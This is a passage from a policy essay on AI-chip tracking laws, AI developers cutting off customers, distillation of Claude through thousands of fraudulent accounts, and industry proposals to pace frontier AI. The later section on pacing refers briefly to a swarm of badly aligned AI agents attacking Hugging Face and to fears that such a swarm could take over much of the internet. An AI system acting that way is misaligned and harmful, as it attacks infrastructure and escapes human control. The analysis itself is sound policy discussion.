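Foster's plans are better evidence of where tracking might lead. According to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026), he intends to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require an advanced processor to verify its licence to operate before connecting. He has not hidden this intention, and the requirement is close to the half of his 2025 plan that the Chip Security Act left out. Congress would have to pass the bill, however, which is a stronger safeguard than leaving the decision to one Secretary.

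### China's complaint about the H20

The bill began to affect the chip trade long before any committee voted on it. On 31 July 2025, about two weeks after Nvidia announced that Washington would let it resume H20 sales, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned the company to explain suspected backdoors in the H20, meaning hidden ways to control a chip or take data from it. The agency cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking, and claimed that American AI experts had described Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely as mature. It published no evidence of a backdoor in the H20.

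Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, replied on 5 August in a post on the company's website that its chips had no backdoors or kill switches and should never have them. He argued that a single hidden control would be a gift to hackers, and compared it to the Clipper chip, a 1990s American plan for encrypted telephones whose keys the government could obtain. Researchers found flaws in the design, and the plan failed.

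Reber was responding both to Chinese officials who suspected such controls and to some American policymakers who wanted them. In a distinction that later proved awkward for Nvidia, he wrote that software for finding or wiping a lost phone is acceptable because the owner chooses to use it, whereas a permanent control in the hardware takes that choice away.

In December Nvidia confirmed that it was developing software that could estimate where its chips were. TRT World describes an optional update that customers would install themselves and that would estimate location from timed replies to Nvidia's servers. It would work first on Blackwell chips. This fitted Reber's distinction, but it also confirmed that tracking was technically feasible, as the Chinese agency had suspected. It did not show that anyone could switch a chip off.

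### How suspicion helps domestic suppliers

A buyer does not need proof of a backdoor to change suppliers. Suppose the advantage of Nvidia's chips over Huawei's is worth A to a Chinese cloud company, and the company would lose L if an outsider disabled them. It does better to buy from Huawei if it thinks the chance of that is greater than

A ÷ L.

If the loss would be 20 times the advantage, a suspected 5 per cent chance of that loss is enough to cancel the advantage. Nvidia's denials help only if the buyer believes them, and a buyer cannot easily check them by inspecting tens of billions of transistors. Nvidia also cannot promise what a future Congress will do, and Foster's plans give Chinese buyers a fair reason to worry about that.

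Nvidia's H20 sales fell from $4.6 billion in the quarter that ended in April 2025, before the licence requirement stopped sales, to about $50 million in the quarter that ended in October, even though Washington had allowed sales to resume. Its finance chief blamed the lack of large orders on geopolitics and growing competition in China. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an opinion piece against the bill, puts Huawei's shipments of AI chips in China at 572,000 in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier.

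These figures are consistent with suspicion driving buyers away, but they don't separate its effect from other causes. Chinese officials discouraged H20 purchases, and they had reasons unrelated to backdoors. They wanted customers for domestic chips, and Lutnick's remark about getting Chinese developers addicted to American technology probably added to their opposition. Buyers also knew that Washington had already cut off the H20 once. The Huawei figures are also hard to reconcile with Kessler's estimate that the company could make no more than 200,000 AI chips in 2025, unless it was shipping old stock or the two counts cover different products.

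Still, the mechanism is plausible, and China's government can benefit from the backdoor claim without believing it. American supporters of tracking helped China by discussing remote shutdown in public. If they want foreign customers to accept the tracker, a clear legal ban on adding a lock later would be more persuasive than another assurance that nobody plans to add one.

### Spoofing, security holes and lawful buyers

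Critics can object that smugglers will fake the answers, using the methods Avellar and Grunewald described, or leave a chip disconnected. Supporters can reply that a check can be useful without catching everyone. A forged label costs very little, whereas forging signed answers from 10,000 chips takes skill and can fail in more ways.

Some people who want stronger controls think the bill gives smugglers too much room. In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Laiba Rehman (2026), who claims no legal expertise, objects that the audits only have to be "periodic". A company that knows when inspectors are coming can move chips before they arrive, which is why nuclear inspectors make some visits at short notice. Rehman also objects to the long deadlines. Commerce could fix both problems without new legislation, since "periodic" does not rule out surprise visits and the deadlines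 are only upper limits.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other American chip companies, called the required mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. It argues that rushed features could create security weaknesses in products that had none. TRT World cites security specialists who think designers can add location checks without compromising the chip or its user's confidentiality. That is believable for a check that only reads a signature and measures a delay, because such a check need not accept any commands. The register is a more serious weakness, because a spy who stole it would learn where advanced chips are across much of the world.

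The claim that the mechanisms may be infeasible is harder to defend. Infobae, citing *MIT Technology Review*, reports that Nvidia's representatives privately assured Foster that the company could comply. Foster admits that they never put this in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed it. But the company has since deployed its own tracker, and the June text requires only techniques that are feasible when the Act becomes law. A September 2026 study by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington research group, found that electronic tracking was also the cheapest option.

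Some other companies support the bill, including GeoComply, which works on location verification. GeoComply argues in *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* that better checks would be good for American security and industry. It may well be right, but it would also benefit from a requirement to verify locations.

Lawful buyers would mainly face delay, paperwork and the risk of a false alarm. CBO expects the bill to require ten extra government employees and $12 million through 2031. It puts the private cost below $214 million a year, the level at which a federal mandate counts as large, but this estimate covers only companies that need no export licence and would have to supply information. CBO leaves out the cost of meeting new licence conditions because the law on mandates does not count it. Most companies that export the most advanced chips need licences,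 so the estimate largely excludes them.

False alarms could also overwhelm the bureau. If a million chips were due to report each week and one in a thousand failed to for an innocent reason, officials would receive 1,000 false alarms a week, or 100 for each of the ten new employees. Allowing time to repair faults would reduce that number, and officials could ignore isolated failures and investigate when whole clusters stop reporting. Buyers would then depend on the bureau's judgment, which they may not want if its decision affects their next order.

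Townhall's contributor, who voted for tighter satellite controls as a congressman in 1998, warns that lawful buyers will go elsewhere. After those controls took effect, foreign manufacturers built satellites without American parts and advertised them as free of American export rules. The precedent is a good warning about controls in general, but it applies less well to a tracking requirement than to a ban. He also groups the Chip Security Act with two bills that would restrict sales directly, so it is hard to tell how much harm he expects from tracking alone.

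Supporters can offer buyers something in return for tracking, because the June text tells the Secretary to recommend ways to relax export rules for chips that carry the mechanisms. A country that cannot get enough chips today might accept tracking to get more, but a buyer in Germany or Japan, who can already get them, would gain much less. The Secretary could also waive the requirements if they hurt American competitiveness, but only after finding that they conflict with national security and that existing powers cannot deal with competition from foreign chips. This exception protects American sellers and benefits their customers only incidentally.

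### Nvidia makes tracking compulsory

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia made its previously optional tracking software mandatory for some overseas cloud providers that specialise in AI computing, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. These providers will have to use Fleet Intelligence, which grew out of the software Nvidia announced a year earlier. It identifies and locates their chips for Commerce Department audits. Nvidia will also visit customers after delivery to check that the chips are still there.

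This abandons the distinction Reber drew in 2025, because the owner no longer decides whether to run the software, though it is not a kill switch. It also puts much of the Chip Security Act's main idea into practice without waiting for Congress. The tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips, fewer than the 140,000 that the Center for a New American Security gave as its middle estimate for smuggling in 2024 alone. Customers with the least to hide are the most likely to have installed it so far, so making it compulsory matters more than one would expect from the number of chips covered.

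TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia has not disclosed any penalty for refusing its new demand. A provider that already owns thousands of Nvidia chips, with software written for them, has the strongest complaint, as it would if a firmware update added locks. Nvidia also controls the provider's supply of compatible replacements.

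## 2024–2026: companies that cut off other developers

Companies that make AI models have power over their customers much like Nvidia's, and can use it faster. Most customers reach a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send requests to the developer's computers and get answers back. The developer can cut off a customer's access in minutes.

Between 2024 and 2026, American AI developers cut off access to their models, or announced that they would, for customers in China, Chinese-owned companies elsewhere, and a coding tool that a competitor had bought. They usually cited security or their terms of service, though some also stood to benefit from the cutoffs.

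### OpenAI's block on China

In late June 2024 OpenAI emailed developers in China that it would block API traffic from unsupported countries from 9 July. It had never officially sold its services in mainland China, but many developers there used the API anyway, often through proxies that hid their location. OpenAI gave no reason in the email beyond the list of supported countries. A month earlier it had reported closing accounts that belonged to covert influence campaigns, some of them Chinese, but it did not link those closures to the block.

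Nozick's baseline is hard to apply here. OpenAI had usually given these developers access, so they lost something they had come to rely on, but OpenAI's terms had never entitled them to it.

They could switch without much trouble. Within days Alibaba, Baidu and the start-up Zhipu were offering free use of their own models and help with switching. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its own cloud, said eligible customers in China could still use them from data centres abroad. Security therefore cannot have required cutting off everyone in China, although Microsoft may have known more about its customers than OpenAI did about anonymous proxy users.

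OpenAI gained little competitively, because Chinese rivals took the customers. RTÉ reports that the absence of ChatGPT and similar American products spurred the growth of Chinese models, much as the chip controls gave Huawei more buyers.

### Anthropic's ownership rule

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also refused to serve customers in China, but Chinese companies could still sign up through subsidiaries in other countries. It closed that route on 4 September 2025. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) bars a company from using Claude, wherever it operates, if companies headquartered in an unsupported region own more than half of it, directly or indirectly. The Decoder notes that the rule took effect immediately and also covers owners in Russia, Iran and North Korea.

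Suppose a company in Shenzhen owns 60 per cent of a holding company in Singapore, which owns 60 per cent of a software firm in London. Multiplying the shares gives the Shenzhen company only 36 per cent of the London firm, but it controls the firm through the holding company. The US Treasury counts such chains step by step when it applies sanctions. Anthropic's rule refers to control as well as ownership, so it would probably exclude the London firm.

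Anthropic gave a security reason and a competitive one in the same paragraph. The first was that Chinese law can force a company to share data or help the intelligence services, whatever its managers want. The second was that Chinese companies could use Claude to improve their own models and compete with firms from the United States and allied countries, a group that includes Anthropic.

Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) mentions only the military and intelligence concern, which an Anthropic executive had described to the *Financial Times*. The executive also said the rule would cost Anthropic low hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. That is some evidence that the concern is sincere, but a company might accept the same loss to slow down its rivals.

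A Chinese-owned firm could move to Chinese models, to models that anyone can download, or to another American supplier with a looser rule.

### Training on another model's answers

The competitive worry concerned distillation, which means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues at Google described the best-known version in 2015. The student sees the probability that the teacher gives to every possible answer. For example, a language model might give the next word in a sentence a 70 per cent chance of being "mat", 20 per cent of being "rug" and 10 per cent of being "floor". Training adjusts the student to minimise

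−Σ p(w) log q(w),

where p(w) is the teacher's probability for the word w and q(w) is the student's. The sum is smallest when the two sets of probabilities match.

API customers normally see only the words the teacher generated, so the student learns to predict that text as it would any other document. Over many samples, about seven in ten will contain "mat", so the student still ends up close to the teacher's probabilities, but more slowly. A distiller can speed this up by having the teacher write out its reasoning or grade the student's answers.

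Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, and Anthropic accepts in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that the method is legitimate. In February 2026, it complained that three Chinese laboratories had distilled Claude without permission, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It counted more than 13 million exchanges by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot AI and 150,000 by DeepSeek.

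DeepSeek, the most famous of the three, made less than 1 per cent of these exchanges. Even that could have been useful, because in January 2025 DeepSeek had needed only about 800,000 examples to distil its R1 model into several smaller ones. Across all three, the accounts averaged roughly 700 exchanges each, which a busy programmer might send, so a limit on each account would not have caught the campaigns. Anthropic instead looked for patterns across accounts, such as shared payment methods and thousands of near-identical requests.

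Anthropic's evidence sounds strong. The company traced the DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers and matched other accounts to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. But Anthropic did not publish the underlying records, so outsiders have to rely on its account, and it used the findings to argue for chip export controls it already supported. Fortune (2026) asked where illicit copying ends and standard industry practice begins.

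Anthropic also argued on safety grounds that a model distilled this way is unlikely to keep the teacher's safeguards. This is plausible, because a student model learns to refuse dangerous requests only if its training includes refusals. But the new developer could add its own safeguards, so the argument depends on how careful that developer is.

The American laboratories began to work together against distillation. Anthropic said it was sharing technical signs of distillation with other laboratories, cloud companies and the authorities. In April, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were exchanging such information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group.

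Shared warnings make it harder for a distiller to move from one supplier to the next, but they also spread mistakes. Suppose three laboratories each wrongly flag one honest customer in a thousand, independently of one another. If each acts only on its own flags, a wrongly flagged customer usually loses one supplier. If each also acts on the others' warnings, about three honest customers in a thousand lose all three.

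### Blocking an abuser or a nationality

When a supplier bans an account for distillation, it is responding to something the customer did, and the customer can dispute the evidence or promise to stop. An ownership rule applies regardless of what the customer has done, and the customer can comply only by finding new owners.

The best argument for the broader rule is that individual bans do not last. Anthropic described networks of resellers that replaced each banned account with a new one. It said one network ran more than 20,000 accounts at a time and mixed distillation with ordinary requests. Beijing might also later give orders to a customer that has so far done nothing wrong.

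All three laboratories were already under a ban when they used Claude. They gained access by lying about who they were, and a company willing to do that will also lie about its shareholders. The ownership rule falls most heavily on firms that answer truthfully, such as a Chinese-owned games studio in Singapore that only wanted help with its code. Anthropic gave no dates for the campaigns, so its figures cannot show whether the rule reduced them.

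Chinese companies are not the only ones accused of distilling models without permission; OpenAI complained about Elon Musk's xAI in 2026. A supplier could admit Chinese-owned customers after stricter identity checks, cap their volume and forbid them to train on the answers. This would cost more to run, and some distillers would get through, but honest customers could keep their access. Keeping access also matters to customers who rent computing power, and Washington took up the question of foreign customers in that market in late 2026.

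### OpenAI and Cursor

Cursor is a program for writing code with AI models from several companies. According to The Indian Express' *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI’s models* (2026), Musk's SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI, agreed in June 2026 to buy Cursor's maker for $60 billion and completed the purchase in August. On 28 August OpenAI told SpaceX that it would stop supplying models to Cursor.

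OpenAI explains in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that its contract with Cursor gave it a limited time to cancel after a change of owner. OpenAI proposed 12 November as the last day, giving Cursor 76 days' notice, the most the contract allowed. Cursor would get no new OpenAI models in the meantime.

OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms. After Musk bought Twitter, the company had broken a contract with OpenAI, and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service. OpenAI added that it had more responsibility for how customers used its technology because of its forthcoming model, Astra. It did not accuse Cursor of wrongdoing, and it praised Cursor's staff. As with the Chinese subsidiaries, the decision was based on ownership, but the concern was the past conduct of the owner's companies rather than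 their country of origin.

Cursor's users would have lost some convenience. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026), they could connect their own OpenAI accounts and pay for them separately, but not use them for features such as autocomplete and background agents. They could also install OpenAI's coding assistant, Codex, inside Cursor or choose another model, such as Claude. Michael Truell, one of Cursor's founders, said that OpenAI accounted for about 5 per cent of Cursor's traffic. He also said that Cursor had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure", although OpenAI sells a rival coding tool.

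That rivalry is the main reason to doubt OpenAI's explanation. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) concluded that the withdrawal strengthened Codex and turned access to models into "a competitive instrument". OpenAI and Musk had also just fought a lawsuit in which he demanded $150 billion. Anthropic faced the same new owner, but it had agreed to obtain computing capacity from SpaceX and so had a commercial reason to stay on good terms.

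OpenAI let the service continue past 12 November. *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced a new agreement with SpaceX on 2 December. Cursor, now called Grok Build, kept its access and would also get the Astra models. The agreement includes stronger protections on how SpaceX may use OpenAI's models and their outputs. The companies did not disclose the financial terms.

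OpenAI set a deadline, chose a penalty it could cancel, and cancelled it once it had a better contract, a method Schelling would have recognised. The outcome fits OpenAI's stated worry, because a company afraid of distillation would ask for a ban on misusing outputs. It also fits a commercial negotiation in which OpenAI wanted more money. Either way, OpenAI now has much stronger grounds for complaint if SpaceX breaks the new terms, and it did not have to predict a breach to get them.

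### What competition law says

If OpenAI had gone ahead, American competition law would probably not have helped Cursor. Since *United States v. Colgate* in 1919, the Supreme Court has held that a business may generally choose its customers. Section 2 of the Sherman Act makes an exception for a company that improperly gains or keeps a monopoly, but courts rarely find monopoly power in a company with less than half the market. A claim against a supplier that handled 5 per cent of Cursor's traffic and had several substitutes would be weak.

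The main case in favour of a duty to deal is *Aspen Skiing* (1985). One company owned three of the four ski mountains at Aspen, Colorado, and had long sold a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth. It ended the arrangement, then refused to sell lift tickets to its rival even at the full retail price. The Court took this willingness to lose sales as a sign that the company wanted to harm its rival. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Court placed *Aspen* "at or near the outer boundary" of liability.

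Lower courts have read the exception narrowly. Neil Gorsuch, then an appeals judge, wrote in *Novell v. Microsoft* (2013) that the plaintiff must show both an earlier, voluntary course of dealing that was presumably profitable and a refusal that gave up short-term profits and made sense only because it harmed competition.

A model developer might earn $10 million a month from selling to a rival coding tool. If it cuts the tool off and the customers who move to its own product bring in $4 million a month, it has sacrificed $6 million a month, which may suggest that it hopes to recover the money by driving the rival out. If those customers instead bring in $12 million a month, the developer earns $2 million a month more from the start. It has sacrificed nothing, so the claim is likely to fail, even though the rival has lost more customers.

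Critics think the test permits many of the cutoffs that damage rivals most, because those cutoffs are often immediately profitable. They also object that it is more lenient toward a company that never opened its service than toward one that opened it and changed its mind, which gives suppliers a reason not to open their services. In 2020 the Democratic staff of a House antitrust subcommittee urged Congress to override *Trinko* and revive the essential facilities doctrine, under which a monopolist must share something that its rivals need and cannot reasonably duplicate. The Supreme Court has never endorsed that doctrine.

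The closest precedent for a closed API is Facebook's treatment of Vine, a short-video app that Twitter owned. In 2013 Facebook blocked Vine from using a connection that let people find their Facebook friends on the app. The Federal Trade Commission challenged this and similar cutoffs in 2020. The next year a judge ruled that Facebook could lawfully have a general policy of refusing access to competitors. Particular cutoffs might have been illegal, but they had happened too long ago for him to issue an injunction. The FTC sued seven years after Vine was cut off, and a start-up that depends on someone else's model would not survive that long without access.

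Defenders of the present law reply that companies will invest less in things they may have to share, and that judges are bad at setting prices. With AI, a court might also order a laboratory to keep serving a customer the laboratory considers dangerous. A duty to deal would therefore need a safety exception, which every supplier would then claim.

Competition law is stricter when several companies agree to refuse the same customer than when one company refuses alone, and these stricter rules also limit agreements among laboratories to pause development together. Exchanging signs of fraud is legally much safer than agreeing on a blacklist. In either case, competition law does not require a court to decide whether a security reason is sound unless someone has shown serious harm to competition.

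### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it would not sell to the public. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious flaws in software, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and that attackers could use such a model to break in. Under a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access so that they could repair their own and shared software first.

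The launch partners included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. About 40 other organisations that maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use. Anthropic later announced that it was extending the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries.

This is the hardest of the private cases because the security reason is unusually good. Suppose defenders need d days to find a flaw, repair it and install the repair everywhere, while attackers with the same model need a days to find and exploit it. If both get the model together, users are exposed for d − a days. Giving defenders a head start of h days reduces that to

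d − a − h.

If repairing a flaw takes 90 days and preparing an attack takes ten, an 80-day head start for defenders removes the exposure, and a longer one adds nothing for that flaw. But attackers can also work out a flaw by studying its repair, so people who install updates late remain at risk even after a head start of the right length.

The restriction also limited which companies could use the best available tool for finding flaws. CrowdStrike could learn what Mythos did well, and build products around it, months before a small security firm could try it. A software company outside the programme had to use a weaker model or wait for someone else to find its flaws. The excluded companies had done nothing wrong and could not easily obtain a substitute, whereas the Chinese developers in 2024 had been able to switch to other models within days.

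It is less clear whether Anthropic gained. It gave up sales to the general public, and some of its partners, including Google, make competing models. But the programme was good publicity and tied important customers more closely to Claude. Amazon and Google were already investors in Anthropic. Keeping the model from most customers also made it harder to distil, which helps Anthropic whether or not anyone intended to use the model for an attack.

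A general release in April would have been reckless if Anthropic's description of the model was accurate. The fairer complaint is that Anthropic alone chose who counted as a defender. It could have lessened that power by publishing its criteria, letting any maintainer of important software apply, and tying the end of the restriction to the progress of repairs. The model above supports the last step, because a head start protects people only while there are flaws left to repair. But each more capable model will find new flaws, so a temporary privilege could become permanent for the same few companies.

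### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic was itself subject to a protective measure in the same year. According to The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026), the company had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon and was the first frontier developer to put models on classified government networks. Anthropic refused to let the government use Claude for mass domestic surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted permission to use the model for any lawful purpose, and negotiations broke down.

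On 27 February 2026 President Trump and Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, announced that they would remove Anthropic from the government's supply chain. On 3 March Hegseth formally found that the company was a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon ordered its own offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them on Pentagon work. The measures first announced were broader and barred defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, "even if unrelated to the military", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

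The government stopped buying from Anthropic because it disliked the company's terms, as a customer normally can, but it also told other customers to stop using Anthropic in defence work. Anthropic could keep training models and selling them elsewhere, but any company with military contracts now had a reason to avoid it. Anthropic's rivals gained, and OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified networks within hours of the break.

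The government had relied on two statutes, and the courts reached opposite results on them. On 27 August the district court in California set aside the designation made under a law that defines a supply-chain risk in terms of sabotage or subversion by "an adversary". It held that a company enforcing its contract in good faith did not fit that definition, and that the government had unconstitutionally punished Anthropic for speaking in public. The court called the government's record of its reasons "slim". It also issued a permanent injunction, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026).

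On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise manipulate" it. According to the National Law Review, the majority counted Anthropic's training as manipulation because it built in restrictions that stopped Claude from doing certain tasks. In a passage quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the judges said they had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but that what the company does determines whether the law applies.

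The judges also disagreed with the California court about retaliation. They accepted that Anthropic's public statements were protected speech but concluded that Hegseth had responded to the failed negotiations, not to the speech.

The Pentagon had a reasonable concern that if the military relied on a model, the supplier could decide in the middle of a war which tasks it would perform. China's regulator voiced a similar fear about remote controls in Nvidia's chips. But the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) points out that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate its government model after deployment. The court thought it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could, in theory, send updates, as nearly every software supplier can. The firm asks whether, on this reading, a cloud company would become a security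 risk by warning that it will cut off a customer who doesn't pay.

Seventeen former national security officials told the court in October that the decision would discourage safeguards. One of them was Jake Sullivan, who had announced the tougher aim for chip controls in 2022. According to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, the officials argued that no company can promise to develop its products safely if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes may lead to a designation. They also pointed out that the Pentagon remained interested in Mythos while excluding the company that made it.

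Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). On 20 November, with the request still pending, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed pro-executive decisions in three major cases since 2018. Until the court rules otherwise, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems and the work contractors do for it, but the September ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government.

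## 2025–2026: proposals to limit development by agreement

Chip controls, sabotage and cutoffs all let one party limit another without its agreement. Voluntary limits avoid coercion only if the developers and governments that accept them could have refused without unbearable consequences. But a limit on dangerous AI is of little use if the most reckless developer can ignore it. Most proposals therefore need a way to deal with those who refuse, though the first ones from inside the industry had none.

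### The calls to slow down

In late July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools (Fortune, 2026). They did not call for a stop or a pause (The Decoder, *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*). The letter had 1,224 signatures, and OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, according to the blogger thezvi (*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

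The letter was not binding. Its signatories kept working, and their employers promised nothing. The signatories wrote that no laboratory could slow down alone under "intense competitive pressure". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* compares this situation to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting even though both would gain from cooperating. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had helped shape the letter's wording.

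The US government was already slowing some releases on its own. Fortune reports that in the two months before the letter, Anthropic had to suspend two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. The government had published few rules for these interventions, so a company might well have preferred an agreement with known terms.

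Anthropic's chief executive went further in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. AI was starting to speed up the development of its own successors, and the swarm of agents that attacked Hugging Face in July had shown what a badly aligned group of AI systems might attempt. He feared that a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet within six to 12 months. He proposed three steps:

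1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the same continuing access as employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Only the first step was binding immediately, and only on Anthropic. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Elon Musk also endorsed the essay, but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thought research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. A company could then still use a dangerous model internally, including to build the next one.

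The promised access was also hard to deliver. In December, thezvi wrote in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the laboratories were letting evaluators in but, to protect trade secrets, were not treating them fully as employees.

President Trump rejected a slowdown. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes his remark that "whoever wins AI wins". It also quotes the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, which called the plan an attempt to curb China's AI and exclude China from global governance. The complaint had some basis, since Amodei wanted to keep chips and chipmaking equipment from China so that it would not overtake the United States during a slowdown, according to the Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

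On 25 September, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November. China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The reporting channel does not limit what either country may train, but it might have helped if the July swarm had broken into a Chinese laboratory, because news of OpenAI's discovery could have reached Beijing quickly.

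### Speed limits and how to measure them

On 30 November, Amodei and OpenAI both published more detailed plans. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but he now wanted legislation. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, the legislation would require independent tests, give the government power to block unsafe models, and make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build a more advanced one. Regulators could extend the wait.

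The wait would matter most if AI made development very fast. A laboratory that needs 120 days to build each model, and uses each model to build the next, would produce about three generations a year without a wait and 1.7 with a 90-day wait. If automation cut the building time to ten days, the laboratory could produce 36 a year without a wait and 3.7 with one. Amodei compared the wait to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor.

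Anthropic will try a 14-day wait on its own, which in the fast case would still allow about 15 generations a year. It has also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January. That is a real sacrifice, but a company can start a voluntary delay when it is convenient and end it whenever a rival catches up.

Such a law would bind American developers whether or not they agreed, but it would not bind Chinese ones. For China, Amodei supports three bills, including the Chip Security Act. His plan therefore relies on regulating American companies and withholding chips from Chinese ones, and he hopes for talks later. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, thinks legislation could become more likely once Democrats take control of Congress in January. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders already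 have a stricter bill that would permanently ban superintelligence.

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass people. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before its models crossed each threshold. For the first threshold, this would include showing that it could still monitor what its models were doing. But InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) points out that they did not say how anyone would enforce the limits or what governments would do.

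They suggested setting the thresholds partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = e^(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ),

where N is the number of pieces in the text and pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the piece that actually came next. A lower score is better. A model that gives every correct piece a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4.

The score depends on how a developer divides the text. Suppose one laboratory cuts a passage into 100 pieces and its model assigns each a probability of one in four. Another cuts the same passage into 50 longer pieces and its model assigns each a probability of one in 16. Both models give the whole passage the same probability, but the first has a perplexity of 4 and the second 16. An agreement would need a common text and a common correction for such differences. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, concedes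 that the scores are hard to compare between laboratories and miss gains from methods such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI has published its own scores, but outsiders cannot check them.

### What happens to those who refuse

Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty cannot impose duties on a state that hasn't joined it unless that state consents. Treaty designers therefore have to influence outside states some other way, usually through those states' suppliers.

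Al Ramiah and colleagues divide the work of their "pause button" into setting rules, enforcing them and checking compliance. They compare it to income tax, where an employer withholds tax before paying wages, an auditor later looks for evasion, and the tax office collects what is missing. Similarly, chip licences and customer checks would block most forbidden training runs in advance. Audits and records of chip use would reveal others, and regulators could then seize the chips or fine the data centre.

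The early blocks matter because a large run may finish before an auditor arrives. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention two figures common in such proposals: a cluster speed of 10^20 operations a second and a ceiling of 10^25 operations per run. At 40 per cent of its rated speed, such a cluster would reach the ceiling in just under three days.

Members can seize chips and levy fines only where they have jurisdiction. The regime would constrain a non-member earlier, when it tried to buy chips and manufacturers refused to sell or production quotas had left none. Al Ramiah and colleagues want experts to revise the ceiling as training methods improve, so a member that agreed to one limit could later be held to a much lower one. It would have consented to the procedure, but not to every limit the experts might set.

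Under Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement, an international agency would inspect each country's regulation of frontier AI, and countries without a certified system could not import advanced chips. The ban would apply even without proof of a dangerous training run. A small group of chip-producing states could run the whole scheme.

A country that dislikes the terms can stay out, but if every producer has joined, it has nowhere else to buy. The producers would then resemble the employer in Zimmerman's example, who also blocks the boat. Producers could reduce the problem by certifying any country that met published standards and letting it appeal a refusal. A country would still face pressure to join, but it would know what the standards required.

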